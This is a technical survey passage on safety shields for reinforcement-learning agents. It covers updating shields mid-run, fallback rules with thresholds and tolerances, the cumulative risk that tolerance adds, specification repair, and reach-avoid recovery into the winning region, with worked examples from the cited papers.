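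*Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) describes a satellite that collects measurements from several base stations on Mars and sends each an instruction in reply. If one station breaks down, the satellite needs a new controller, because the old one would wait forever for the missing data. But simply starting the new controller could leave another station waiting for an instruction that the old controller was due to send.

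They split the old specification at the moment of the update. The new controller must fulfil every duty that arose before then, such as replying to a measurement. Permanent requirements stop producing new duties, and the new specification replaces them. In the water tank, the rule about the valve would lapse at the update, but if the valve had been open for one second, the new controller would still have to keep it open for two more.

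Under this division, "never enter an unsafe state" is a permanent requirement, so it ends with the old controller and the new specification has to repeat it. A scheme that transfers only unfinished duties therefore doesn't carry over the old shield's safety certificate. It complements the membership test, which checks whether the current state is safe but doesn't account for unfinished duties unless the model's state records them.

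Finkbeiner and colleagues also propose a small program that runs alongside the old controller and tracks its open duties, which avoids storing the entire history. They tested a strict version of the handover problem, in which the new controller must be able to take over at any moment, and a weaker one, in which it must be able to take over only in a specific situation. On 21 pairs of old and new specifications, a controller for the strict version existed in 17 cases. In each of the other four, the takeover was possible from some situations but not all, for example from 3 out of 9.

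One of these failures involves a controller that grants access to a shared resource. The old duties can require a grant, while the new specification forbids any grant without a request made after the update, so no controller can satisfy both. A shielded agent faces a similar conflict when it can fulfil a duty only by taking an action that the new shield forbids. Waiting a few steps before switching may resolve this, since the old controller can fulfil the duty first.

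Waiting helps only if a suitable moment comes. The method in *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) therefore constructs a controller for the transition, which guarantees that the system reaches a state where the update can take place and that the update is correct. The membership test only recognises such a state and doesn't steer the system towards it. An earlier version, *Assured and correct dynamic update of controllers*, already allows both the requirements and the assumptions about the environment to change. Such guarantees hold only if the assumptions about the environment are true. On the ledge, where either action can end in a fall, no controller could guarantee reaching the depot.

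### Stored backup plans

Control engineers use a similar idea when a computation fails to find a safe plan. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter for systems that move continuously, such as a pendulum or a car. At each step, the learning agent proposes an input. The filter searches for an N-step plan that begins with an input as close as possible to the proposed one, respects all limits and ends in a terminal set, a region where a known controller keeps the system safe indefinitely.

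Sometimes no such plan exists, even though the filter found one a step earlier. The filter then looks for a plan with a shorter horizon. Suppose N is 10 and the filter last found a full plan at step 40. At step 41 it searches for a plan of 9 steps, at step 42 for one of 8, and so on. Each of these shorter plans exists because the rest of the plan from step 40 is one. If the filter finds no new full plan, the system reaches the terminal set by step 50, and the known controller takes over.

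The basic version assumes that the model is exactly right along the planned path. The version for uncertain models tightens the limits more for later steps in the plan, so that the true path stays within them with a chosen probability. For linear systems, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves that the backup controller from the last step where the search found a plan keeps the system within its limits at all later times, even if the search never finds another.

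The argument works because the filter uses the same model in every search. If a new model replaces the old one at step 41, the rest of the old plan may violate the limits under the new model, and the search for a 9-step plan may also fail. The system therefore has to store the old plan with the old model, as it would an old shield. It can then carry out the remaining 9 steps under the original certificate, provided the old model was right.

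A stored plan takes less memory than a stored shield but gives the agent less freedom. In a random environment, a fixed list of actions isn't enough, because the agent needs a response to each possible outcome. The backup is then a strategy that takes the action with the lowest old Q in every state the agent can reach.

### Why the old guarantee weakens when the new shield disagrees

All these methods depend on the old model being right, and the event that makes the agent rely on it is also evidence against it. Suppose the old set contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ. This figure applies to all runs of the procedure taken together. The agent falls back on the old shield only in those runs where new data have removed the certificate from its current state. If this happens with probability q, then

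P(old set wrong | certificate lost) = P(old set wrong and certificate lost) / q ≤ δ / q

With δ = 0.01 and q = 0.02, the bound is 0.5. In 10,000 runs, the old set may be wrong in 100, and the state loses its certificate in 200. If all 100 are among these 200, the old set is wrong in half the cases where the agent relies on it.

This worst case is plausible. When an old interval is too low, it wrongly certifies a state, and further data tend to correct the error and remove the certificate. When the old interval is right, only noise removes the certificate. So bad runs are likely to be overrepresented among those in which the agent needs the old shield. Brorholt and colleagues use δ = 0.1 for their intervals with a stated confidence. At that level, the bound is useless for any event whose probability q is 0.1 or less, since δ/q is then at least 1.

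If the old set is wrong, the old bound may not apply, but the agent won't necessarily have an accident. On the ledge, the risk of retreating would still be at most 0.14 if the new set contains the truth. An operator running thousands of episodes can still say that the old set is wrong in at most 1 per cent of them, but can't use that figure for the particular drone that has just lost its certificate.

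The intersected shield is more exposed to this problem because it fails if either set is wrong. If each set has an error probability of 0.01, the probability that at least one is wrong is up to 0.02. Dividing by q = 0.02 to condition on the event that made this shield necessary gives a bound of 1, so the shield that covers the most states has no guarantee in that case.

A local calculation can improve the bound considerably, because the certificate on the ledge depends only on the two outcomes of retreating. Brorholt and colleagues divide δ equally among all uncertain transitions. If a model has 1,000 of these and δ is 0.1, each interval has an error probability of 0.0001, so the probability that either of the two intervals for retreating is wrong is at most 0.0002. If the ledge loses its certificate with probability 0.02, the bound for this event is 0.0002 / 0.02 = 0.01. Here q must be the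 probability that the ledge itself loses its certificate, which is smaller than the probability that some state does.

The designer can also choose a smaller δ from the start. For Hoeffding intervals, reducing the error probability of an interval from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes it about 37 per cent wider. In the example with q = 0.02, the same reduction lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.005. However, the old shield certifies fewer states when the intervals are wider. The value of q is also usually unknown. The designer can estimate it by simulating many runs of learning and replacement in environments drawn from the old model set, but the estimate depends on which environments are chosen.

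## Choosing the least dangerous action when no shield covers the state

Sometimes the new shield gives no certificate for the agent's state and the old one can't be used either, because new observations have refuted its model or because the agent had left the old shield's winning region before the switch. The agent still has to act, so it can only compare the available actions by violation probability and take one with a low probability.

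### A threshold and a tolerance

Brorholt and colleagues build this comparison into the shield itself. Their formula uses the probability of staying safe, which should be at least 1 − θ. In terms of violation probabilities, the rule is:

```
ALLOWED ACTIONS IN STATE s
allowed ← all actions a with Q(s, a) ≤ θ
if allowed is empty:
    allowed ← all actions a with Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) + κ
```

V(s) is the lowest Q(s, a) in the state, so the agent always has at least one action. The tolerance κ determines how many others it may take. With κ = 0 the agent may take only the safest action, and a positive κ leaves the learning algorithm some choice. The default values are θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01.

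The rule comes from Galesloot and colleagues, whose fallback allows every action within κ of the one closest to the threshold θ. When all actions exceed the threshold, the closest is also the safest, so the fallback allows every action within κ of the safest. Their safety theorem does not cover this fallback. They set κ between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the benchmark. In their Pac-Man maze, θ and κ are both 0.01, so one choice in an uncertified state can add as much risk as the threshold allows for the whole future from a certified state.

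An older version, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), measures closeness by a ratio. Its δ-shield allows an action a if δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s), for a δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action available, and the shield can fall back on that action in critical situations. Jansen and colleagues argue against absolute thresholds because in some states every action is risky but one is still relatively safe. They also warn that a sequence of bad choices, each allowed by the shield, can lead to a violation with high probability.

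The ratio and the difference treat dangerous states very differently:

| Lowest violation probability in the state | Highest value allowed with δ = 0.5 | Highest value allowed with κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 |

With δ = 0.5, the δ-shield blocks nothing once the safest action's violation probability reaches 0.5. The additive tolerance is better for an agent already in a high-risk state.

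The additive rule becomes more permissive just outside the winning region. With the default values, the shield blocks an action with a value of 0.055 in a certified state with V(s) = 0.049. In a slightly worse state, with V(s) = 0.051, the limit rises to 0.061 and the shield allows the same action. Setting κ to 0 outside the winning region removes this jump.

Jansen and colleagues also suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress on its task and restoring it once progress resumes. An agent in an uncertified state should not do this, because a lack of progress does not justify accepting more danger there.

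### The rule on the ledge

When the new interval for retreating is 0.09 to 0.17, it conflicts with the old shield. Retreating then has a value of 0.17 and continuing has a value of 0.1164. Both are above θ = 0.10, so the shield uses the tolerance.

| Upper bound on falling while retreating | κ = 0.01 (limit 0.1264) | κ = 0.03 (limit 0.1464) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | continue | continue |
| 0.14 | continue | continue or retreat |

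With a bound of 0.17, the shield would allow retreating only if the tolerance κ were at least 0.0536. A bound of 0.14 does not refute the old shield, but it matters if the system has overwritten that shield. With that bound and κ = 0.03, the shield allows both actions, and the agent picks the one with the higher expected reward. If it retreats, it accepts up to 0.0236 of additional risk.

Continuing from the ledge has a risk of 0.1164 only if the agent is careful in the corridor, but the corridor is in the new winning region, so the shield also permits the shortcut there. An agent that continues and then takes the shortcut has a risk of up to 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.10 = 0.154. This is more than the 0.14 for retreating, even though the agent chose the safest action on the ledge and then obeyed the shield. To keep the risk at 0.1164, the agent has to keep taking the action with the lowest Q after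 it re-enters the region.

### How the tolerance adds up

Neither Brorholt and colleagues nor Galesloot and colleagues calculate how much repeated use of the tolerance can raise the violation probability, but it can be bounded by induction. Let V_k and Q_k be the values with k steps left, and let U_k(s) be the worst-case violation probability of an agent that at every step takes some action within κ of the safest. Then U_k(s) ≤ V_k(s) + kκ.

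With no steps left, U and V are equal. If the claim holds for k − 1 steps, then for the action a that the agent takes in s,

U_k(s) = max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U_{k−1}(s′)

≤ max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′) + (k − 1)κ

= Q_k(s, a) + (k − 1)κ ≤ V_k(s) + kκ

If the agent uses the tolerance on T steps and takes the safest action on all others, the extra risk is at most Tκ. With κ = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 after 100 such steps and no longer limits the risk, since no probability exceeds 1. With κ = 0.05, which Galesloot and colleagues use in two of their benchmarks, it reaches 1 after 20 steps.

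The loss can be this large. Suppose an agent must walk along a path and then cross a gap, where it falls with probability 0.10 whatever it does. On the path it can step carefully, with no risk, or hastily, with a 0.0111 chance of falling. V is 0.10 everywhere on the path, and the value of a hasty step is 0.0111 + 0.9889 × 0.10 = 0.11, which is within κ = 0.01 of the safest action. With θ = 0.05, the shield therefore allows hasty steps all the way. If the path has 10 steps and the agent takes them all hastily, its risk is 0.195, close to the bound of 0.20. With 100 hasty steps its risk is 0.71, while a careful agent's risk is still 0.10.

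The simplest remedy is to set κ to 0 while the agent is uncertified. If the learner needs some freedom, the designer can fix the total extra risk and divide it by the number of steps left. For a total of 0.01 over 100 steps, κ is 0.0001. The same proof works if κ is replaced by the actual difference Q(s, a) − V(s) at each step, so the system can instead add up these differences and set κ to 0 when the total reaches a limit. The bound also requires that the agent stop exploring at random, because a random action can exceed the tolerance by any amount.

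### Worst-case, best-case and point-estimate values

So far, Q has been the worst case over the model set. Brorholt and colleagues also test the best case, which they call optimistic. If an action has a 10 to 30 per cent chance of leading to an unsafe state and the limit is 20 per cent, a worst-case shield blocks it and a best-case shield allows it.

In an uncertified state, what counts is the order of the actions, which can also depend on this choice. Suppose an agent can retreat or climb. It has retreated 1,000 times and fallen 130 times, and it has climbed 10 times and fallen once. With Hoeffding intervals and an error probability of 0.01 each, the values are:

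| Value used | Retreat | Climb | Safest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.181 | 0.615 | retreat |
| Point estimate | 0.130 | 0.100 | climb |
| Best case | 0.079 | 0 | climb |

The best case is useful for learning, because a few extra attempts at the climb do little harm over thousands of training episodes and may reveal a safer route. An agent that is uncertified in the middle of a real task gains almost nothing from such exploration, since it learns how dangerous the climb is only by attempting it. For this agent, the worst case is the right measure because it is the only one of the three that gives an upper limit on the risk at a stated confidence.

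However, a high worst-case value can reflect missing data as well as danger. In the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, cautious shields did not always produce safer policies. In the aircraft environment, the agent found an imperfect route early on, which looked safer than the alternatives because the agent had more data on it. The shield then kept the agent on this route even if a safer one existed. The same can happen on a recovery path, where an agent that chooses by the worst case can favour well-tried actions over better ones.

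A point estimate does not reflect how much data it is based on. The smoothing that Brorholt and colleagues use gives every outcome of an untried action the same probability. If one of two outcomes is a fall, the estimated risk is 0.5, and if one of ten is a fall, it is 0.1. The ranking of untried actions then depends on how finely the designer has divided up the outcomes, not on how dangerous the actions are. In an environment where an ant has to get round a predator, agents with this estimator hardly ever left the starting area.

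### When all actions look equally bad

The shield allows everything when all the actions' values are close to 1, because the values then lie within the tolerance κ of each other. This happens when there are no data and every action can lead towards an unsafe state. The confidence intervals then run from nearly 0 to 1, so the worst-case model puts almost all the probability on the worst outcome, and every action's worst case is a near-certain violation.

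Long lookaheads have the same effect even with good data. Suppose that at every step the safest action has a 0.06 chance of a fall, and the agent looks 100 steps ahead. V(s) is 1 − 0.94^100 = 0.9979. Another action has a 0.30 chance of a fall now, but the agent can return to the safest action afterward. Its value is 0.9985. The difference is 0.0005, so with κ = 0.01 the shield allows an action that is five times as dangerous at the next step.

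In Brorholt and colleagues' implementation, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest estimated reward, so it chooses by estimated reward when actions tie on safety. The reward includes a penalty for violations, but an agent that has rarely been in this part of the environment won't have learned much from that penalty.

One way to break such a tie is to shorten the lookahead. Over 10 steps, the violation probabilities in the example are 0.46 and 0.60, and the shield blocks the dangerous action. Another way is to compare the ratio of the actions' chances of staying safe. The dangerous action leaves the agent with 0.70 / 0.94, or about 74 per cent, of the best available chance, however long the lookahead is. The δ-shield's ratio test doesn't help with the longer lookahead because it compares violation probabilities, which are almost equal at 0.9979 and 0.9985.

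A short lookahead should only break ties, not replace the long one. Jansen and colleagues used a shield that looked 10 steps ahead to protect Pac-Man from the ghosts while an agent learned over 300 episodes. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four ghosts, in the largest maze, the agent never won with or without the shield. Looking 10 steps ahead wasn't enough to stop several ghosts from encircling Pac-Man.

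If the tie comes from missing data, a different lookahead won't help. The designer can instead use point estimates, or the old model if nothing has refuted its figures for these actions.

If the actions are still tied after that, the agent can choose between them by task performance. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shields commonly replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or with the action of a fixed backup controller. Their shield instead simulates several steps ahead, replacing every unsafe action in the simulation with a safe one, and picks the action with the best simulated outcome for the task. In their gridworlds, even short simulations could be enough to find the best path. Their proof that the agent never violates the safety requirements assumes that it starts in a state covered by the backup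 controller, so an agent in an uncertified state can use their method of choosing but can't rely on the proof.

### Experiments in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues ran the most extensive test of the two-part rule, with 21 configurations run 100 times each. The configurations differ in the estimator, how the agent explores, the number of episodes between shield updates and the lookahead. Two are baselines, one with no shield and one with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

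The environments have between 202 and 2,000 states. They include the aircraft, the two roads, the gravity well, the ant that has to get round a predator and may slip towards it, and a field of sinkholes with several goals of different value. After training, a model checker calculated the exact probability that the final policy produces an unsafe episode. The table gives this probability as a percentage for each number of episodes between updates.

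| Environment | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 12.9 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Ant and predator | 9.7 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Sinkholes | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Two roads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gravity well | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 8.2 |

As with the aircraft, policies for the ant and the sinkholes were safer when updates were rare, and only the gravity well showed the opposite. No single interval gave the best reward either. The ant's reward rose from −10.74 with updates every 250 episodes to 6.17 with updates every 1,500, while the reward in the sinkholes peaked at 84.78 with updates every 500 episodes and fell to 54.40 at 1,500.

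They also recorded how often the shield had to use the tolerance. Best-case shields rarely used it, since without data they classify almost every action as safe. The aircraft environment was the only one where the cautious shields still relied mostly on the tolerance after the first updates. The other plane changes altitude at random, and its behaviour takes more data to learn than that of a fixed obstacle.

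The aircraft results are therefore the best evidence on how an agent fares when it relies on the tolerance for a long time. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the 5 per cent threshold. This does not isolate the effect of the tolerance, because even a shield that always meets its threshold can exceed it over a whole episode.

The shields still made the policy much safer where unsafe behaviour earned a high reward. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes on the two roads and in 99.2 per cent at the gravity well, despite a penalty for violations. At the gravity well, the shield with the true probabilities reduced the rate to 4.5 per cent, and the default learned shield reduced it to 3.9 per cent. A longer lookahead also made the policy safer there, but lowered its reward. The policy was unsafe in 47.1 per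 cent of episodes with a lookahead of 6 steps, 4.0 per cent with 100 steps and 1.5 per cent with 200 steps, while the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

In this study, shields change only between episodes, so agents reach uncertified states because data are scarce or because they drift there, never because a new shield has just replaced the old one. The experiments therefore test the fallback, but not the case where an agent loses its certificate because the shield changes during an episode. They also keep the tolerance κ at 0.01 throughout, so they don't show how much of the remaining risk comes from it.

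### Ranking actions without probabilities

A shield for sure safety can't compare actions by their probability of a violation, because it treats the environment as an adversary. Outside the winning region, that adversary can force a violation whatever the agent does, so every action is equally bad by this standard. Researchers who study games between a system and its environment have looked for finer ways to compare actions.

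Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin proposed best-effort synthesis in a paper subtitled "Doing your best is not harder than giving up". One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every behaviour of the environment that the other can handle, and against at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. According to *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), such strategies always exist, and where a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. Computing a best-effort strategy takes doubly exponential time in the size of the goal in the worst case, the same as computing a winning one. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports that an algorithm tailored to planning problems is much faster than the general method, and that returning a best-effort strategy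 instead of giving up is feasible in practice.

An agent following a best-effort strategy would also stay in the winning region if it got back there by chance. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes a test that classifies every situation the strategy can reach by whether success from there is certain, merely possible or impossible. The strategy is best-effort if it does as well as any strategy could in each of these situations. So if the environment happens to cooperate and the goal becomes enforceable, the strategy will enforce it.

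On the ledge, this criterion doesn't decide between retreating and continuing. The environment may make either action fail while the other succeeds, so neither dominates. The criterion does rule out clearly inferior actions. If the shortcut through the corridor fails whenever the careful walk would, and also when the rock is wet, then the careful walk dominates the shortcut.

Another approach is to count how many disturbances it takes to cause failure. Eric Dallal, Daniel Neider and Paulo Tabuada studied safety games in which a move occasionally has an unintended result, called a disturbance, and they assumed nothing about how often this happens. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended the work to many other goals. A strategy is k-resilient if it succeeds whenever fewer than k disturbances occur, and the resilience of a state is the largest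 k for which a k-resilient strategy exists from that state. The paper's algorithm computes resilience by repeatedly solving the game without disturbances, and the number of times it does so grows linearly with the size of the graph.

Neider and colleagues prove that states outside the winning region have resilience 0 in all games where one side or the other always has a winning strategy, which include safety games. So resilience ranks the states inside the region but not the uncertified ones outside it. Neider and colleagues also ask how a system might use lucky disturbances to recover from a losing position, but leave this for future work.

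The designer can still get a ranking by counting rare events as disturbances instead of ordinary moves of the environment. If gusts count as disturbances, the drone's cell next to the building enters the winning region with a resilience of 1. A cell one step further away has a resilience of 2 if the drone can move back after the first gust, so the drone should head there. This ranking needs no probabilities, but the certificate no longer covers gusts. The ranking also places the two actions on the ledge equally because a single slip is fatal either way, even though continuing gives the agent two chances to slip.

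### Weakening the specification

If no action meets the safety requirements, another option is to change the requirements. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this while the agent is running. A GR(1) specification lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must keep as long as those assumptions hold. Algorithms can compute a shield from such a specification in polynomial time.

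Their example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water has risen too high, and it must stay off after methane appears, because it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, every action breaks one of the two guarantees. The repair then proceeds in steps:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened, here by dropping the assumption about high water and methane.
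2. A second program checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees.
3. If it can't, the program produces an example of how the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses such examples to weaken the guarantees.
4. The second program computes a new shield.

In the mine, the repaired guarantee requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Which guarantee to weaken depends on the judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood, which the programs cannot infer from the conflict alone.

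Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it didn't, with 10 random seeds and 20 test episodes per seed. With the repair, every test episode met the repaired guarantees. They also tested a shield that enforced both original guarantees where possible and let the agent choose when the two conflicted. That agent spent 99 per cent of its time in the winning region and earned slightly more reward, −747 compared with −765, but none of its episodes met the repaired guarantees. It always pumped after high water, with or without methane. This is a strong argument against letting the learned policy choose in the few states the shield doesn't cover.

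The second test uses the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The original shield is based on the assumption that the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step, but it actually loses two once the level has fallen to 48. The repair changes the assumption to "one or two" and leaves the guarantee unchanged. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode with the original shield and never with the repaired one.

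The repaired winning region does not always contain the current state, although Georgescu and colleagues state that it does. They infer this because the repaired assumptions allow everything observed so far and the new guarantees are no stricter than the old ones. A variation of their own example shows that these properties are not enough. In their simplified rules, the submarine rises 4 positions per step and the greatest depth is 92, so surfacing from there takes 23 steps. At the faster loss rate of two units of oxygen per step, the ascent uses 46 units, so a change with 48 left does no harm. Suppose the faster loss begins when the submarine is at the bottom with 40 units left. The original shield allows this position because the ascent would need only 23 units at the old rate. After the change, the submarine runs out of oxygen before it reaches the surface, so its state is outside the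 repaired region. Yet a submarine that starts at the surface with a full tank can still keep the guarantee by staying shallow, so a check from the start of the game would not show that the guarantee needs weakening.

The membership test is therefore also necessary after a repair. A better solution is to use the current state as the initial state in the check, so that the repair weakens a guarantee if the agent can't keep it starting from that state. This works when there are several guarantees. If the only one is "never enter an unsafe state", as on the ledge, weakening it leaves the agent without protection, and it is more useful to rank the actions by their probability of leading to an unsafe state.

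The repair also takes time. Georgescu and colleagues pause the agent's normal operation during the repair, and they note that the exchange between the two programs can become a bottleneck for large specifications. Pausing works for a simulated submarine, but a real one would keep losing oxygen, so it needs to take the least dangerous action immediately and use the repaired shield once it is ready.

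## Steering back into the new winning region

An agent that takes the least dangerous action at every step may still spend the rest of the episode outside the winning region, with most of its actions blocked. It can instead aim for recovery, which means reaching the region without a violation. After that, the shield works normally again.

### Why the agent cannot force a safe return

From a safe state outside W, the largest winning region for sure safety, no strategy can guarantee that the agent reaches W safely under the model that defines W. If one could, the agent could follow it and then remain in W, so the state would already belong to W. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example with a state where the environment's next input alone determines whether the system becomes unsafe. A shield that acts there is too late, because it can change only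 the system's output.

The argument also works with a threshold. If a strategy brings the agent safely into the region with probability at least r under every model in the set, and the agent then takes the safest actions, its violation probability is at most (1 − r) + r · θ. The term 1 − r covers the cases where it doesn't arrive, and r · θ covers the risk after arrival. V(s) can't be larger than this sum, so

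r ≤ (1 − V(s)) / (1 − θ)

Outside the region, V(s) exceeds θ, so the probability r of a safe return is below 1. Under the new model, V(L) is 0.1164 at the ledge and θ is 0.10, so no strategy can return safely with probability above 0.982.

There are several ways in which an agent can get back all the same:

- It can be lucky. On the ledge, continuing leads to the corridor with probability at least 0.94, and the corridor is in the new region.
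- The environment may be less dangerous than the worst case that the shield assumes.
- The computed region may be smaller than the true one.
- New data can enlarge the region while the agent is outside it.
- In an episode of fixed length, fewer remaining steps mean less remaining risk, so a state can regain its certificate simply because time passes.

The winning region can be too small because the abstraction is coarse. In the water tank, a valve that has just opened at 91 litres lets in at most 6 litres before it can close, so the tank cannot overflow. But in a model that records the level only in blocks of 10 litres, 91 and 99 are the same level, so the state is uncertified. Three seconds later the valve closes, and the tank is back in the region.

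A short horizon can also shrink the region, but only for shields like the predictive filters described earlier. These filters exclude states from which the system would need more than N steps to reach the terminal set, so a smaller N can exclude more states.

Sometimes the winning region is defined for one particular policy. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) sorts the states outside that region into those that are already unsafe, those that are safe but cannot return, and those that can return through a finite sequence of recovery actions. For the third group, it trains a correction to the original driving policy. Return can be guaranteed from these states because the original policy wasn't the best one available.

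### Recovery as a reach-avoid problem

A reach-avoid problem asks for the strategy with the highest probability of reaching a target set within a time limit while avoiding a set of forbidden states. Here the target is the new winning region, or a part of it, and the forbidden states are the unsafe ones. Let R_k(s) be the highest probability of safe arrival within k steps that the agent can guarantee over the model set. It is 1 in the target and 0 in unsafe states. In all other states, R_0(s) is 0 and

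R_k(s) = max over actions a of min over P in the model set of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R_{k−1}(s′), summed over the next states s′

The recursion follows from the definition in the same way as the one for V.

When the agent is on the ledge and the target is C and D, continuing has a value of 0.94. Retreating has a value of 0.86 if the upper bound on falling is 0.14. The agent should continue, which also has the lowest violation probability.

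Engineers already use learned versions of such values for robots. According to *DUGM-R* (2026), a system called ABS uses reach-avoid values to optimise the commands that a recovery policy follows. ABS trained these values only with static obstacles, and its reported results extend only to slowly changing scenes. Values computed from an old model can likewise mislead an agent after a switch, so the system has to recompute R with the new model.

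### When recovery and the lowest risk disagree

Unlike minimising the violation probability, maximising the chance of reaching the new winning region ignores the risk after arrival and counts an agent that stays safe outside the region as a failure.

Ignoring later risk can lead the agent to choose the less safe action. Suppose the upper bound on the probability of falling while retreating from the ledge is 0.11 instead of 0.14. The ledge is still uncertified. Continuing has the better chance of arrival, 0.94 against 0.89, but the corridor carries a further risk of 0.06. The total violation probability is therefore 0.1164 for continuing and 0.11 for retreating.

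The other difference can matter much more. Suppose a drone is hovering in a gusty yard beside a hangar. Each step of hovering has a crash risk of at most 0.006. Flying into the hangar takes one step and has a crash risk of at most 0.15, but the drone is permanently safe once inside. The shield has a threshold of 0.10 and always looks 20 steps ahead. Hovering for 20 steps has a crash risk of up to 1 − 0.994^20 ≈ 0.113, so both options exceed the threshold and the yard is uncertified.

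| Steps left in the episode | Risk if the drone hovers to the end | Risk if it flies into the hangar now |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.113 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

An agent that maximises its chance of reaching the region flies in both cases, which is the wrong choice with 20 steps left. An agent that minimises the shield's 20-step violation probability hovers in both cases, because at every step the probability is 0.113 for hovering and 0.15 for flying. With 200 steps left, that agent will probably crash, so neither objective is reliable on its own.

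Minimizing the violation probability gives the right answer in both rows if the lookahead covers the rest of the episode. Hovering is then safer with up to 27 steps remaining, and flying is safer with 28 or more. So an agent with that much lookahead doesn't need a separate recovery objective, except to break ties. An agent with a shorter lookahead needs one because otherwise nothing in its objective steers it toward a region beyond its horizon.

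The target should also depend on how many steps are left. With 20 steps to go, the drone only needs to survive three steps of hovering. With 17 left, the risk of hovering to the end is 0.097, so the yard meets the threshold. The chance of surviving those three steps is at least 0.982, compared with 0.85 for the hangar.

### A procedure with a margin and a time limit

```
STEER BACK
before the first step:
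    target ← safe states with V(s) ≤ θ − margin
    compute R_1, ..., R_N for this target, where N is the time limit
for k = N, N − 1, ..., 1:
    s ← current state
    if s is in the target: resume normal shielding and stop
    if the lookahead of V covers the rest of the episode:
        take the action with the lowest Q(s, a);
        break ties by the chance of reaching the target
    otherwise, if R_k(s) is at least a minimum set in advance:
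        take the action with the best chance of reaching the target in k steps
    otherwise: leave the loop
if the current state is in the target: resume normal shielding
otherwise: alert the operator and take the action with the lowest Q(s, a)
           at every step until the episode ends or somebody intervenes
```

Without a margin, the agent could stop at a state where V(s) only just meets the threshold, and one unlucky step would take it out again. The margin also makes the two objectives more alike. On the modified ledge, a margin of 0.05 excludes the corridor from the target, because V(C) is 0.06, so the agent has to reach the depot. Its chance of getting there is 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 through the corridor and 0.89 by retreating, so it retreats, as it would if it minimised its violation probability. With a margin of 0.03, the corridor would stay in the target and the two objectives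 would still lead to different choices.

The minimum chance keeps the agent from trying to reach W when it is very unlikely to succeed. Without it, if flying into the hangar carried a risk of 0.95, the reach-avoid objective would still prefer that 0.05 chance of arrival to hovering, which has a chance of 0. Under sure safety, every state outside W has a value of 0, so the agent has to use one of the finer rankings described for uncertified states.

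A longer time limit never lowers R, but it takes more computation and leaves the agent outside the region for longer. The designer can raise N until the values hardly change. When the limit expires, the agent should not just restart it, because each restart adds steps of risk that nobody has accepted. The designer must decide beforehand who receives the alert and whether the agent may end its task early.

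After arrival, the risk that the agent ran on the way still counts towards any limit for the whole episode.

### Methods built for the agent's own mistakes

Most published recovery methods deal with a learned policy that proposes a bad action while the shield and its winning region stay the same. One example is the k-stabilizing shield, which *Shield Synthesis* (2015) introduced for hardware controllers. It monitors an unverified controller and replaces any output that would take the system out of the winning region. After each wrong output, it may override the controller for at most k consecutive steps.

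Könighofer and her co-authors illustrate this with traffic lights on two roads. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and green may pass from one road to the other only after both have had red. The controller wrongly orders green for both roads, then green for only the first road in the next step. If the shield replaces the first order with green for the second road, it must show red for both roads in the next step, so it overrides the controller twice. If it replaces the first order with red for both roads, it can follow the controller in the next step.

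The algorithm finds such corrections by working backwards from the states in which the shield no longer overrides the controller. It computes within how many steps the shield can force a visit to one of these states. Because the controller's future orders are unknown, this bound must hold whatever the controller orders.

Sometimes no finite k exists, even though a correct controller does. Könighofer and colleagues tested nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data line. They found a k between 2 and 5 for six sets and no finite k for the other three. For those cases they propose admissible shields, which choose the correction that ends the override soonest if the controller cooperates. In their fail-safe mode, if a second error occurs during recovery, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but stops trying to return control. This mode lowered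 k to 1 or 2 for the six sets that already had a finite k.

In these cases the system never leaves the winning region, because the shield replaces the wrong output before it takes effect. "Recovery" means that the shield stops overriding, so a k-stabilizing shield can't bring back an agent that is outside the region because the region changed. The cooperative choice still applies, since an uncertified agent can prefer the action that leads back soonest if things go well. This doesn't help on the ledge, where both actions can reach the region in one step.

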